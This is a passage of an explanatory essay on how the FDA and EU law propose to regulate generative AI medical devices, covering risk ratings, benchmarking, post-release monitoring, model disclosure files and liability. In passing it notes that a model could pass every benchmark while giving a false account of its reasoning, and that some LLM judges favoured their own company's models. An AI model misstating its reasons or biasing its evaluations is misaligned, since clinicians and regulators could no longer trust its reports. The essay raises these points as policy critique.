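On 18 August 2026 the FDA used a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for comments on how it should evaluate generative devices. The paper is not guidance, even in draft. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. New rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a discussion paper on medical AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance years later.

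The agency would rate the risk of each function on two axes. One is how directly the software leads to action, from giving general information, through recommending a specific action, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports several of the agency's examples:

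| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The acne software in the Utah pilot would rank high on the first axis once physicians stop approving each prescription, but low on the second.

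A developer could not lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a message that tells a patient what to do. The agency would also consider whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. It would count both false reassurance and unnecessary alarm as harms, so a chatbot could not pass by telling every patient to go to hospital.

Neither axis of the risk rating measures how well anyone understands the model. A seven-item checklist and a large language model would get the same rating if they did the same job with the same consequences. Understanding affects the rating only indirectly, in that the agency may rate software for patients as riskier because patients cannot check its output.

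The agency is considering a two-stage assessment before a device goes on sale. The first stage, benchmarking, would test the finished product on large numbers of prepared cases. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

- **Safety:** recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical skill:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication.
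- **Generalizability:** giving reliable answers when testers repeat or reword a question, and performing well for different groups of patients.
- **Agentic conduct:** planning safely, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device under more realistic conditions. The agency describes five approaches: a developer could run the device on old patient records, run it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its outputs on real cases, or carry out a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial. Some devices might not need a prospective study.

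### Where competence replaces explanation

This approach follows the argument that validated performance can justify using an opaque model. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's summary of two studies which concluded that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current rules. Both recommended regulating it somewhat like doctors, with exams, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. The FDA says its own approach draws on these recommendations at a high level.

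None of the ten elements requires the developer to explain how the model produced an output or to test whether its stated reasons are faithful, so a model could do well on all ten while giving a false account of why it recommended a treatment. A few elements address related problems. The communication test covers automation bias, and the uncertainty test counts false confidence as a safety failure. Repeating and rewording questions could also expose some of the unstable answers described earlier.

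The comparison with doctors supports using several kinds of test, but it is a weaker reason to trust the results. Exams are a useful measure of doctors because a person who can diagnose a difficult case can usually notice that the X-ray is missing. This is not always true of models, as the altered exam questions showed. Updates also weaken the comparison, as they did the one with drugs. Supervised practice is the more useful part of the comparison because it tests the device with the patients and notes it will be used on.

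The agency also has to choose a standard for judging the results. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard is much easier to test against. If the median clinician misses five clots in every 100, a few hundred cases without a miss would be strong evidence that the device does better, but not that its fatal errors are rare.

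The judges who grade the device, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the company selling it and the developer of the underlying model. This would prevent the favouritism that some language models showed when judging models from their own company, but it would not make them stricter. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether outside organizations could maintain the test data and do part of the assessment. That could make it harder for developers to train their models on the test questions.

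### Less evidence before release and more monitoring after it

The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and look for gradual changes in performance.

Monitoring can detect faults that appear only after an update or with new kinds of patients, but it finds rare errors slowly. Suppose a device makes a fatal error in one of every 2,000 patients. It would have a 22 per cent chance of making no fatal errors in 3,000 test cases. If hospitals use it for 1,000 patients a day and clinicians review ten of those cases at random, they will take 200 days on average to find the first fatal error, and the device will have made about 100 by then.

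Reports of deaths might reveal the fault sooner, and reviewers could find it faster by checking the riskiest cases instead of a random sample. Understanding the model would help them identify those cases. For example, if engineers know that it tends to ignore recent surgery, clinicians can review every patient who has just had an operation. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for early evidence when errors are mild or easy to reverse, but a poor one when they are fatal and rare.

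The agency may not accept the trade in practice. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier guidance already allowed post-release evidence to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

### Files on the underlying models

Many medical products run on another company's language model, and that company may reveal little about the model. According to Covington, the FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device and let the model's developer voluntarily send the agency a file that device companies could cite with permission. The file would cover the model's design, the source of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, and promises to give notice of updates, according to Innolitics. Filing it would not authorize the model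 for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, and the company selling the device would still have to prove that the device is safe and effective.

Such files would reveal more about the model to the agency, but they would not make the model less complex. The agency would keep the files confidential, so doctors would learn nothing new from them. The promise to announce updates may be the most valuable part, because a device company cannot repeat its tests after a change it does not know about. But the agency acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A hospital or device company with enough bargaining power could instead demand a fixed version and advance notice of updates in its contract.

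### Objections to the proposal

The agency received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but objects to the idea of general "competency" in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants developers to show how well a device performs specific tasks, where it is unreliable and what uncertainties remain.

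The calibration results in rheumatology showed that the Chamber is right about this. It objects that the claim is too broad, but it does not object to judging devices by measured performance or ask the agency to require better explanations instead.

The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that helps a patient prepare for an appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This is true, but the reason is that a doctor will see the patient before anyone acts on the first tool's output. When no doctor is involved, the agency has good reason to assume that fewer errors will be caught.

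Others think the proposal is too vague to use. Covington notes that it does not specify how much evidence each combination of the two axes would require, or how the axes relate to the three existing classes of medical device. It also does not help developers work out whether their software is a device, which for a language model depends largely on the unresolved meaning of "basis". Lenz adds that developers cannot test a device until they know how to set the criteria it must meet, which is difficult when its outputs vary.

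Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that the comparison with doctors has also led some legal experts to question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so software that diagnoses and prescribes by itself does not fit neatly into either system.

### Transparency and oversight under the European AI Act

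The European Union regulates medical software more broadly than the United States does. Under its medical device rules, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device, and the rules contain no general exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. A language model that is not regulated in the United States may therefore need an independent assessment in Europe.

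The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most software that supports diagnosis or treatment.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Its instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose model has no such features could argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to show that users can interpret the output.

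Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. A hospital could meet much of this requirement with training and a well-designed screen. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since trained physicians still followed faulty advice from ChatGPT. Like the FDA's fourth criterion, the two articles concern what a user can do, and neither sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

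Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. The organization that used a high-risk system must explain, on request, the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so most fall outside it.

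The two categories sometimes overlap. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A patient given low priority by a triage system could therefore have a right to an explanation, while the man whose clot a diagnostic model missed probably would not. The explanation would have to cover the system's role in the decision, but not give a full account of how the model reached its output.

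The Act originally required the duties for high-risk medical devices to begin on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the 2026 amendment appears to adopt that date while keeping devices in the high-risk category. Until then, the existing medical device rules continue to apply, so manufacturers still need clinical evidence.

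### Who answers for errors

Transparency rules also affect who is blamed when a patient is harmed. The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that the doctor relies on her own judgement, so a software company can argue that the mistake was hers. That argument is fair if the software showed her the relevant line in the notes and she ignored it, but much less so if she could not have known that the model overlooks surgery in one of every 1,000 patients.

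*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best able to evaluate them. No individual doctor can run 30,000 test cases or inspect a closed model, which supports their argument. Hospitals would still be responsible for mistakes under their control, such as using a device on the wrong patients or ignoring its alerts. The FDA can decide what evidence companies must provide, but American courts decide most claims for compensation, largely under state law.

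Britain has also not settled how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organizations and individuals. In 2025, its medicines and devices regulator set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, which sought evidence on this question.

The European Union has gone further in holding manufacturers responsible for opacity. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. With a black box, proving either the defect or the causal link could be impossible. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it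 unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
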